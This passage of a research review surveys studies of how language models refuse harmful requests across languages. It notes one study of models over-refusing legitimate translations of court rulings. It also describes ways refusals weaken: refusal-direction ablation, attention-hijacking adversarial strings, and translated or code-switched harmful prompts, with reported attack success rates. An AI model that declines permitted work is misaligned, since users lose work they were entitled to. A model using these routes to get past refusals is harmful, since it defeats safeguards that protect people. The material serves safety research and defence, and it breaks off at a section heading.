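Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so it was hard to know whether it was a special case. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) investigated this by adding Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian. On a scale of language resources from 0 to 5, Belarusian is class 3, Yoruba is class 2, and Bashkir and Tajik are class 1.

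Ivanova repeated the experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, it complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These starting points make raw changes misleading. Removing a direction can raise compliance by 75 percentage points in Belarusian but by only 8 in Tajik, however important the direction is. Ivanova therefore calculated a normalised effect:

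Δ = (c_post − c_base) / (1 − c_base)

Here c_base is the compliance rate before removal and c_post the rate afterwards. The result is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so

Δ = (0.99 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.75 / 0.76 ≈ 0.99

In Tajik the same removal raised compliance by only 7 points, from 92.0% to 99.1%, but Δ was still 0.89. The table gives the normalised effect for every pair of languages, calculated from Ivanova's unrounded compliance rates.

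| Direction taken from | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked well except in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal reliably in any language. That is right for Bashkir but seems too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Both increases are much larger than the margin of error. The Tajik direction is weak, but it evidently captures something the model uses to refuse.

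The value of −1.30 means that removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir, with compliance falling from 87.9% to 72.2%. This is a real change, opposite to the intended one, but the normalised effect makes it look larger. The measure cannot go above 1 but can go far below 0, and it becomes unstable when a model already complies with almost everything. In Tajik, for example, the model initially refused only about 46 of the 572 prompts. After the Tajik direction was removed, the confidence interval for compliance was 89.9% to 94.1%, which corresponds to a Δ between about −0.26 and 0.26.

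### Why the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail

The most likely reason is that the method could not find a clear direction from prompts in these languages. Subtracting averages picks up any difference between two sets of prompts, whether or not it relates to harm. PolyRefuse takes its harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so they also differ in topic and phrasing. If a model only weakly distinguishes harmful Bashkir prompts from harmless ones, these other differences can dominate the result. Scaling the vector to length 1 then gives a weak, noisy difference as much weight as a clear one.

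Ivanova's measurements support this. The silhouette score was 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. Apart from Bashkir and Tajik, which are close on both measures, languages with lower scores had higher compliance. Wang and colleagues' explanation therefore fits this model better than it fits two of their own three models. At the layer Ivanova used, the Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English one. By the formula above, removing the Bashkir direction should leave nearly all of the English direction in place, and removing it had almost no effect on English refusals.

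The choice of layer may be part of the problem. Ivanova took every direction from layer 30, which suited English and Belarusian. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. Bashkir and Tajik directions taken from those layers might work better. The Bashkir result fits the idea that a model needs more layers to bring a low-resource language into the shared form, but the Tajik result is evidence against it.

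Translation errors could also have contributed. Ivanova used Google's translation service and checked the output using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, but was not a native speaker of any of the three languages and was least confident about Bashkir. If a translation made a harmful request vague or garbled, the model would be less likely to refuse it, and the harmful prompts would look more like the harmless ones.

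When the model did refuse in Bashkir or Tajik, removing the English direction stopped most of the refusals, so these results don't show that it has a separate way of refusing in those languages. The difficulty is getting it to refuse at all. Adding the direction tests this more directly, because compliance in these languages is high enough to fall a long way. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Wang and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Gemma, where compliance fell to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. In Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, the three languages where the models were least safe, adding the direction cut compliance by about half.

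Some of the new refusals may not be real. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, added English-derived directions while models answered prompts in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, and counted many more refusals. But in the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the replies counted as refusals only expressed uncertainty about the language. Faruna also found that adding the direction reduced refusals in Arabic, contrary to the general pattern. That result needs replication, because Faruna's starting refusal rate for Qwen2.5-7B in Arabic was only 11%, whereas Aziz and colleagues measured 82.5% with their own prompts.

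### What a shared direction means after a language switch

All these experiments used single messages, each in one language, and open models that are small by current standards. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Still, if refusals weaken after a language switch, the results make it less likely that the cause is unrelated refusal mechanisms in each language. With unrelated mechanisms, a signal triggered by an English message might not lead to refusal when the model answered in Swahili. A shared direction means that the same internal signal can lead to refusal in either language.

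How reliably harmful Swahili prompts trigger a refusal seems to depend on the model. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova tested Swahili, but Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen2.5-7B only 22.9%. Even if languages share a refusal direction, the signal along it may be too weak to cause a refusal. *Minionese* models refusal as a threshold, so that the model refuses only when r̂ᵀx, the projection onto the refusal direction, is large enough. An English threat might therefore push a Swahili question some way along the direction without causing a refusal.

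Researchers measure the refusal direction at the end of the latest message, where the model is about to reply, and information about a harmful request in an earlier turn can reach that point only through attention. An experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests how this can fail. In a model with 1.8 billion parameters, they looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction when the model read a harmful request. These heads normally attended to the request itself. When the researchers appended a string of text designed to prevent refusal, the heads attended to that string instead, and the signal along the refusal direction fell to about the level of a harmless prompt, even though the full request was still there. This was one string in one small model, and an ordinary Swahili question is very different from such a string. But the experiment shows that a model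 with a working refusal direction can fail to refuse because the relevant heads attend to the wrong text.

The prompts in PolyRefuse are also harmful on their own, whereas the question about foods dangerous to dogs is worrying only in combination with the threat. None of these studies shows that such a combination activates the refusal direction, even when both messages are in English. If a model refused the Swahili question and then stopped refusing once a researcher removed the direction, that would show that the refusal depended on the direction. It would not show that the English threat contributed, since the model might have refused the question without it.

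Ivanova's starting rates show how large the effect of a language on its own can be. A model that already complies with 92% of harmful requests in Tajik can't comply with many more after a switch, so a steep rise in compliance when a conversation moves from English to Tajik could come almost entirely from the language itself.

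## Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili after refusing it in English may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. Similarly, if a user makes a threat in English and then asks a question in Swahili, the model might not connect the two and represent them as dangerous, or it might do so and still not refuse. There is evidence for both kinds of failure, and researchers disagree about which is more common.

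### Two positions at the end of a prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the model's vectors at two places: the last token of the user's instruction and the last of the fixed markers that chat software inserts before the reply. When they left the markers out, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

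Two clusters were defined from instructions that models had handled correctly, one of harmful instructions they refused and one of harmless instructions they answered. At the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model wrongly answered lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it wrongly refused lay closer to the harmless cluster. At the last marker after the instruction, the pattern reversed, and instructions grouped by whether the model refused or answered them. So the first position mainly reflects whether an instruction is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

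Subtracting averages at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the researchers could not tell the directions' effects apart by counting refusals. They therefore asked models about an instruction instead of asking them to carry it out. One prompt said that the user wanted to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. Models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

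A reader of the researchers' post objected that "No" is an answer to the question, and that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making words that express refusal more likely. If so, refusing is more closely tied to language than recognising harm is, because those words have to belong to some language.

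*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation in five model families, though only in some layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. The researchers also examined the first 32 tokens of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks suppressed the harmfulness signal while the model read the prompt, but the signal returned as the model wrote a harmful reply. The returning signal would help little in the dog example, because a list of foods that are dangerous to dogs is harmless text.

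### Refusal and recognition in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues asked which failure explains the gap between languages. They extended PolyRefuse, the translated prompts used in the refusal-direction studies, to 23 languages and tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classed languages that made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as high-resource and those below 0.1% as low-resource.

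On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones, which included Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. Gemma's rate fell from 94.5% in high-resource languages to 70.3% in low-resource ones, Llama's from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Qwen's from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused harmless requests much less often, about 10% of the time in the low-resource languages.

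GPT-4o-mini judged the replies and was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant ones as non-refusals, so the 56% of low-resource replies not counted as refusals did not necessarily give harmful help. The true refusal rate may also be lower than 43.9%. People who checked 600 low-resource replies agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5% of them, but in most of the disagreements only GPT-4o-mini had classified the reply as a refusal.

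To test whether the models recognised harm, Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from harmful and harmless prompts in all ten high-resource languages. They used each prompt's projection onto this direction as its harmfulness score. They then measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models rarely refused. The direction also affected behaviour. Removing it at the best layer cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

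However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores. Aziz and colleagues argue that the models often represent the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

### How a lower score changes the decision

Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 4.5, and every prompt scores 4 points lower in a low-resource language than in English. The scores below are invented.

| Language | Scores of harmless prompts | Scores of harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused |
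|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Low-resource language | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 of 4 |

Within each language, every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1 in both. Yet the refusal rate falls from 100% to 25%. In general, if a language lowers scores by δ, the model refuses only when

s − δ > τ

where s is the score the prompt would have had in English and τ is the threshold. Lowering the threshold by the same δ, from 4.5 to 0.5, would restore all four refusals without adding any refusals of harmless prompts. Real scores overlap more than these, and a real model need not have one sharp threshold.

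The same arithmetic shows how a switch could appear to erase an earlier threat that still has its full effect. Suppose the question about dangerous foods scores 2 in English and the threat adds 3. The total of 5 is above the threshold, so the model refuses. In Swahili the question scores −2 and the threat still adds 3, but the total of 1 is below the threshold. The model no longer refuses because the question scores lower in Swahili. It would also fail to refuse if the whole conversation were in Swahili, so the switch itself would not be the cause.

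### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues used this idea to build a fix that doesn't change the model's weights. They took one harmfulness direction from each high-resource language and trained a simple classifier on the small space these directions span. They then added 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language to the training data and chose a threshold. When the classifier labels a new prompt harmful, the method adds the shared direction to the model's vectors. Otherwise, it removes that direction.

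They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would be useless. Across the six low-resource languages, the method refused 67.2% of harmful prompts and 12.7% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 54.5 points. Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. The unmodified models scored about 34, so CAST brought no gain on average. AdaSteer scored low because it refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

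The 64 extra prompts also helped to train the classifier, so the improvement did not come only from moving the threshold. In a cleaner test, the researchers kept the direction fixed and used examples in the target language to choose only the threshold. One or two examples of each kind often improved classification, which suggests the threshold was in the wrong place.

The remaining failures differed between models. In Gemma, 93.7% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen, 67.8% were prompts that the classifier had labelled harmful but the model still answered after the method had added the direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen still answered most of the ones it caught. A better threshold would therefore fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma but far fewer in Qwen.

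A refusal produced by steering is weak evidence that the model recognised the harm. Faruna steered Llama-3.1-70B to refuse nearly all harmful prompts in Yoruba, and a manual check confirmed 92% of the responses flagged as refusals. But Faruna did not measure how often the steered 70B model refused harmless prompts, and the same method made the smaller Llama-3-8B refuse nearly all of them.

Aziz and colleagues may also have measured something other than recognition. They took their vectors at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model will refuse. A low score there could indicate a faint tendency to refuse rather than a clear recognition of harm. This is hard to settle for Llama because Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, close to where Chua and colleagues found the two directions most alike. Taking vectors at the last token of the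 instruction as well would help to separate the two possibilities.

### A harder test of recognition

Wang and colleagues had attributed the gap to models separating harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. High AUCs seem to count against this explanation, but they depend on which harmless prompts the researchers use. The harmful and harmless prompts in PolyRefuse also differ in topic, so a direction could separate them by topic alone. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifier on harmful prompts from other collections, some written by native speakers, but kept the harmless prompts from PolyRefuse.

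Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. One test set paired harmful prompts with unrelated harmless ones. The other, harder set came from XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones in similar wording, in the way that a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. The table shows the probes' AUC for Qwen2.5-7B in some of the languages.

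| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar-looking harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The probe seemed to work in every language when the prompts were unrelated, but with similar-looking prompts it was much worse in the low-resource languages and close to guessing in Amharic. The pattern was nearly the same in a second model, Aya-Expanse-8B.

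Translation may account for part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, the measure counts shared sequences of characters, so two prompts can score as similar even when one word changes the meaning. Results also tended to be worse in languages whose words break into more tokens. Once the researchers allowed for this and for translation quality, resource level no longer had a statistically reliable effect, though nine languages are too few to separate these influences.

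The paper also uses the term "safe requests" for the XSTest prompts that it labels harmful. XSTest's contrast prompts are unsafe, so this is probably an error in the text. The probe was trained only on English, so it would miss a distinction that a model represents differently in Amharic.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report an even weaker match with English. They worked with native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, who corrected translated prompts and also rewrote them to suit the local culture. For each language the researchers took the average difference between harmful and safe prompts, and calculated how much of the English difference remained:

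share retained = (r_enᵀ r_lang) / (r_enᵀ r_en) × 100%

Here r_en is the difference for English and r_lang is the difference for the other language. The share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. It was sometimes negative, as for Swahili in Qwen2.5 (about −1%), where harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones.

That is hard to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found harmful prompts well separated in every low-resource language they tested, at almost the same layer of a Qwen2.5 model. The choice of prompts is the most likely reason for the difference. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models encode the harmful concepts but do not route them to the safety mechanism. They cite a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. The reply shows that Mistral understood the request, but the model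 might still not have represented it as harmful. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

Failure to act on recognised harm is therefore a good explanation for why Gemma, at least, complies with many blatant requests. It is less convincing where a small difference in meaning separates a harmful request from a harmless one. The dog example is even harder to explain this way, because nothing in the Swahili question itself marks it as harmful.

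### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* follows the signal further, from the recognition of harm to the written refusal. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. The model has 19 layers, nearly all of which send each token through six of 128 sub-networks called experts. It writes out its reasoning before it answers.

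The researchers trained a probe to identify which of six languages a prompt was in. Its accuracy was 99.6% at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The middle layers therefore carry much less information about language, as the three-stage account predicts. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indic languages were also nearly parallel. However, the difference vector between harmful and harmless prompts was longer in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25), so harm in English produced a stronger signal in a similar direction.

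Kompella and Mahajan compared the model's vectors when it refused with its vectors when it complied, to find the change that accompanies refusal. This difference was small in the early layers and large by layer 18. Its average cosine with the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Recognising harm could still influence refusal, because later layers can turn a signal in one direction into a signal in another.

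Steering showed that the model's representation of harm does influence refusal. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, the logit lens at that layer showed that refusal words had become about five times as likely. The increase shrank over the next few layers and had vanished by the output. When they added the direction for every token the model generated, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful prompts.

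Kompella and Mahajan conclude that refusal builds up as the model writes. That is plausible for a model that reasons before it answers, but the single-step test may be too strict. Refusal words had almost no chance of coming next with or without steering, and brief steering could in principle affect a verdict many tokens later without immediately making those words likely.

The expert sub-networks may explain why the outcome depends on language. At each layer the researchers found the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a prompt was harmful. They compared the English set A with the set B for each other language:

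overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the two sets share six experts, for example, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. That was the average at layer 11, but by layer 18 it had fallen to 0.03, about what chance would give. The model therefore processes harmful prompts in English and the Indic languages with many of the same experts in its middle layers and almost entirely different ones at the end. If a late step is weak in one language, the model could fail to refuse even though the earlier signal was sound.

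The researchers call this a candidate mechanism and did not test it, for instance by routing Hindi prompts through the experts used for English ones. When Sarvam-30B answers in an Indic language, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning are in English script, and the logit lens shows English safety words such as "harmful" by layer 9. If the model judges whether a prompt is harmful while reasoning in English, the experts it uses to read a Hindi prompt may matter less than the low overlap suggests.

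A partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that also uses experts, found a similar organisation. The model complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indic languages and 7% in English. Its expert overlap also peaked in the middle and fell to chance at the end. In both models, a late group of experts made refusal more likely, while late attention made it less likely. Halving that attention made Sarvam-30B refuse 54% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, with little damage to its ability to predict ordinary text.

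Kompella and Mahajan ran Qwen3 without written reasoning, so the check could not show whether refusal builds up over the reply. They also caution that they studied only one model in depth, relied mainly on a language model to label the replies, and measured the effects of different interventions on different sets of prompts.

### Why the language of the reply matters

A question and its reply are usually in the same language, so most experiments cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reply's. If models recognise harm in a form shared across languages but produce refusals through late, language-specific steps, the reply's language should have its own effect. A model should then refuse a harmful Swahili question more reliably when it replies in English, because its safety training probably covered the English steps much better than the Swahili ones.

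Models differ in how closely safety and language are connected. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared the internal features linked to safety with those that identify the language of a prompt. These were largely separate in Gemma but more entangled in other models. In models with stronger entanglement, changing the safety features was also more likely to disturb the language of the output.

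Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, varied the reply's language while keeping the rest of the task fixed. They gave models a harmful request in English, let them fetch a web page translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili, and told them to answer either in English or in the page's language. In four closed models, the share of harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the models had to use the page's language, mainly because of Chinese and Hindi. Translating the page without changing the reply's language produced no consistent rise.

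This is evidence that the reply's language has a separate effect, but it does not show that the effect occurs in the late layers. The prompt specified the reply language from the start, so that instruction could have affected earlier steps too. The study also shows that a harmless reply is not always a refusal. Nawal and colleagues examined harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi from four smaller models and classified only 40.0% as real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited difficulty with the language or failed to give a usable answer.

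The language a model must reply in can also make it more cautious. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) asked models to translate passages from Swiss criminal rulings, a legitimate task that often involves descriptions of sexual violence. Llama 3.3 refused 1.9% of the time when translating into German and 13.6% when translating into French. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, refused least often when translating into English (4.4%) and most often into Italian (9.0%). The researchers attribute these differences to uneven safety training, so there may be no general rule about which languages make models more cautious.

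A change in refusals after a language switch could therefore come partly from the language the model replies in. Two models that tracked the English threat equally well could respond differently to the Swahili question only because one replied in Swahili and the other in English.

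## Single messages that mix languages

A user could put the English threat and the Swahili question about the dog into one message. The model would not need to recall an earlier turn, but it would still have to combine the two languages to see the danger. Tests of code-switched messages usually find that models refuse harmful requests less often when the request mixes languages. It is less certain how often the models then give harmful help, because some have misunderstood the request.

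### Early results and newer models

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. They gave ten models 315 harmful requests, each written in a mix of nearly eight languages on average. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained harmful content, whether it contained refusal wording, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The table shows average results for the six models in the paper's main comparison. Javanese is included as an example of a low-resource language used on its own.

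| Language of the request | Harmful content | Refusal wording | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
| Javanese | 26.0% | 61.7% | 63.2% |
| Mixed | 30.4% | 54.2% | 74.4% |

A reply can count in more than one column. For instance, 19.7% of the replies from the smaller Llama 3 model contained both refusal wording and harmful content.

Refusal wording was 43 percentage points less common for mixed requests than for English ones, but harmful content was only 16 points more common. Many of the lost refusals were evidently replaced by replies without harmful content. The mixed requests also produced only slightly more harmful content than the Javanese ones, although the models understood the mixed requests better. Much of the effect may therefore come from the low-resource languages in the mixture rather than from mixing itself. Yoo and colleagues found that harmful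 replies became more common both as they added languages and as they used lower-resource ones.

The paper's headline figure is 46.7% more successful attacks with mixed languages than with English. The results for these six models do not support that figure, because their average rate of harmful content was more than twice as high for mixed requests as for English ones. The figure may have come from Qwen 1.5, which had a rate of 46.74% on mixed requests. Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception to the general pattern, with harmful content in 3.2% of its replies to mixed requests and 13.4% of its replies to Korean ones. The researchers suspect that its training data included the original requests, most of which came from a dataset that Anthropic had published.

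They also tested harmless general-knowledge questions. On average, the same six models showed understanding of 97% of these in English and 81% when the languages were mixed. The drop is about as large as for harmful requests, so mixing this many languages confuses models even when they have no reason to refuse.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and few people write sentences in eight languages. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported results for newer models on requests that mixed English with Chinese or Spanish. They split each of 190 harmful requests into the instruction to the model and the harmful act it concerned, then compared how often models refused when only the instruction or only the act was in Chinese or Spanish. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, refusal rates differed by about 5.3 points in three of the four comparisons and by 0.5 points in the fourth. None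 of these differences was statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rates differed by less than 2 points. Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with a difference of 13.7 points in Spanish (95% interval 8.4 to 18.9), or 12.1 points according to a second judge.

For most of these models, it mattered little which part of the request was in the other language. The study compares mixed requests with each other, so it does not show how much less often models refuse them than English ones. Small effects also call for caution, because the amount of translated text could clearly be mistaken for an effect of its position. In the study's pilot, two versions of a request differed by 13.2 points in how often Gemini replied unsafely when one contained more translated parts than the other, and did not differ when the number of translated parts was equal. However,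 these two groups contained different requests and were small (53 and 38).

### Mixed prompts and resource level

*Minionese*, published in July 2026, covers more languages. It has 385 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart, in 18 languages that the researchers sorted into four tiers by resource level. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B under four conditions: full translation; code-switching, in which part of the prompt stayed in English; transliteration, which writes a language in a different script; and "translationese", the result of repeated machine translation.

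When harmful prompts were fully translated, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of them in the highest-resource tier of languages and over 70% in the two lowest tiers. In the lowest tier, the average failure rate was nearly 80% for Llama, 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Failures on code-switched prompts also became more common at lower resource levels, but increased much less. For three of the lowest-resource languages, the failure rate on code-switched prompts was 46% to 85% for Llama and 42% to 62% for Aya. The failure rate on transliterated prompts depended mainly on the language's usual script. It exceeded 80% for several languages with non-Latin scripts, including some with plenty of training text, and was at or near zero for some languages that already use Latin letters.

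Code-switched failures might vary less with resource level because much of each prompt stays in English. Moving to a lower-resource language therefore changes less of the text than it does under full translation.

The researchers also report that the share of language and condition pairs in which Llama mostly refused fell sharply between the second and third tiers, from 75% to 31%. Some of these summary figures need checking. The paper says Aya mostly complied in 95% of the lowest tier's 20 pairs (five languages under four conditions), which allows only one exception. Yet it also gives Aya a failure rate of 0% for two transliterated languages in that tier.

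To explain the failures, the researchers looked at the models' internal vectors. Probes trained separately for each language could usually tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in the upper three tiers, with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the models often failed to refuse. The researchers conclude that the models register the harm but that the signal points the wrong way, so too little of it lies along the refusal direction to cross the threshold. They measured the angle θ between the directions that mark harm in English and those that mark it in each other language. If a harm signal has length s, the most that can lie along the English directions is

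s × cos θ

In the highest-resource tier, the angle was between 40° and 65°, depending on the model, which leaves 42% to 77% of the signal. In the lowest tier, it was between 85° and 90°, which leaves at most 9%. This resembles Aziz and colleagues' account, in which harmful prompts score too low.

These angles are surprisingly large, given that Wang and colleagues found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages and Sarvam-30B's harmfulness directions were nearly parallel too. The difference may be partly due to method. Those studies subtracted one average vector from another, while *Minionese* used the weights of trained classifiers. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of dimensions, many different classifiers can separate the same two groups. The classifiers for two languages might therefore point in different directions even if the model represents harm similarly in both.

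The researchers measured the reported geometry on fully translated prompts, so it cannot directly explain the failures on code-switched ones. They suggest that code-switching disrupts how a model identifies a text's language, more or less independently of how well it represents harm. They inferred this from the pattern of failure rates, without measuring it inside the models. They acknowledge that even their account of translated prompts rests on correlations, and they leave activation patching to later work. Measuring the harm signal in code-switched prompts would be a first step towards testing their explanation of those failures.

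### Where a mixed question lies between two languages

Better measurements exist for harmless questions. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on difficult factual questions, both in English and in versions that mixed English with one of 12 other languages. It scored the answers by F1, which here measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The average score fell from 16.9 in English to between 14.4 and 14.9, depending on the style of mixing. The score of GPT-4.1, the best model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8.

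Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, used some of the same questions to study what happens inside the model. They compared each mixed question with a fully English version and a version fully in the other language. For each of the three, they averaged the model's vectors over the words, then checked which single-language average was closer to the mixed question's average.

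Like Wu and colleagues, the researchers first corrected for the similarity found even between unrelated texts. If c is the cosine similarity between two versions and μ is the average similarity between unrelated questions, the corrected similarity is

s = (c − μ) / (1 − μ)

Anchor Bias is then

AB = s(mixed, English) − s(mixed, other language)

Suppose unrelated questions have a similarity of 0.6, and a mixed question has a similarity of 0.9 with its English version and 0.8 with its version in the other language. The corrected values are 0.75 and 0.5, so the Anchor Bias is +0.25. A positive score means the mixed question is closer to English, and a negative score means it is closer to the other language. The researchers averaged the score over the upper half of the model's layers.

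One study compared questions that put words from another language into English grammar with questions that put English words into the other language's grammar. Across ten models, the average Anchor Bias was +0.246 for questions with English grammar and −0.320 for those with the other language's grammar. Compared with English, F1 fell by 3.5 points when the grammar was English and by 6.2 points when it was the other language's.

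Grammar caused only part of the gap in Anchor Bias. Questions with English grammar also contained more English, about 59% of their tokens compared with 40% in the others. The gap remained when the researchers compared only questions with a more even balance of the two languages. But when they kept the same words and changed their order, the language of the words determined whether the score was positive or negative, and grammar affected only its size.

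The questions written wholly in the other language had the lowest average F1, at 6.7. Mixed questions with that language's grammar averaged 8.7, so for most models mixing lowered scores less than switching entirely from English did. In three Qwen models, however, these mixed questions scored lower than either single-language version, as would be expected if mixing itself makes questions harder, beyond the models' weakness in either language.

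Park and colleagues then tested whether moving the vectors back towards English would help. Within each mixed question, they averaged the vectors of the English tokens to get a vector c. In the last 30% of layers, they shifted the vector h of every token from the other language part of the way towards that average:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αc

The strength α of the shift towards English was greater for questions further from English. The control was a shift of the same kind in a random direction. Across 13 models and four styles of mixing, the shift towards English raised F1 by about 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the random shift. The gain was about 1.3 points for questions with the other language's grammar and under 0.3 for those with English grammar.

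So the distance from English probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but the intervention recovered only a small part of it. The shift still helped when one model had to answer in Korean or Spanish, so the gain did not come only from steering the model towards English answers. Park and colleagues did not test refusals, but the same shift might restore some of them if a model's response to harm also depends on how close a message lies to English.

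Models may do worst on the language mixtures that people find most natural. In the study by Winata and colleagues, native speakers preferred questions that kept the non-English grammar, but the models scored slightly higher on questions with English grammar.

A model's representation of a mixed-language message may not fall between its representations of the same message in each language. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) compared 21,139 sentences in English, Hindi, and a mixture of the two written in Latin letters. They studied encoders, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as classification and do not write replies. In the standard encoders, English and Hindi sentences with the same meaning matched each other better than either matched the mixed version. In mixed text, English words also influenced the encoders much more than Hindi words did.

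Further training on mixed text brought it closer to English but pushed English and Hindi apart. Training the encoders to bring the English, Hindi and mixed versions together balanced the three better and improved detection of hate speech in mixed text. This is some evidence that a poor match between mixed text and its component languages can affect safety classifiers, though not necessarily refusals.

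### Which words influence the reply

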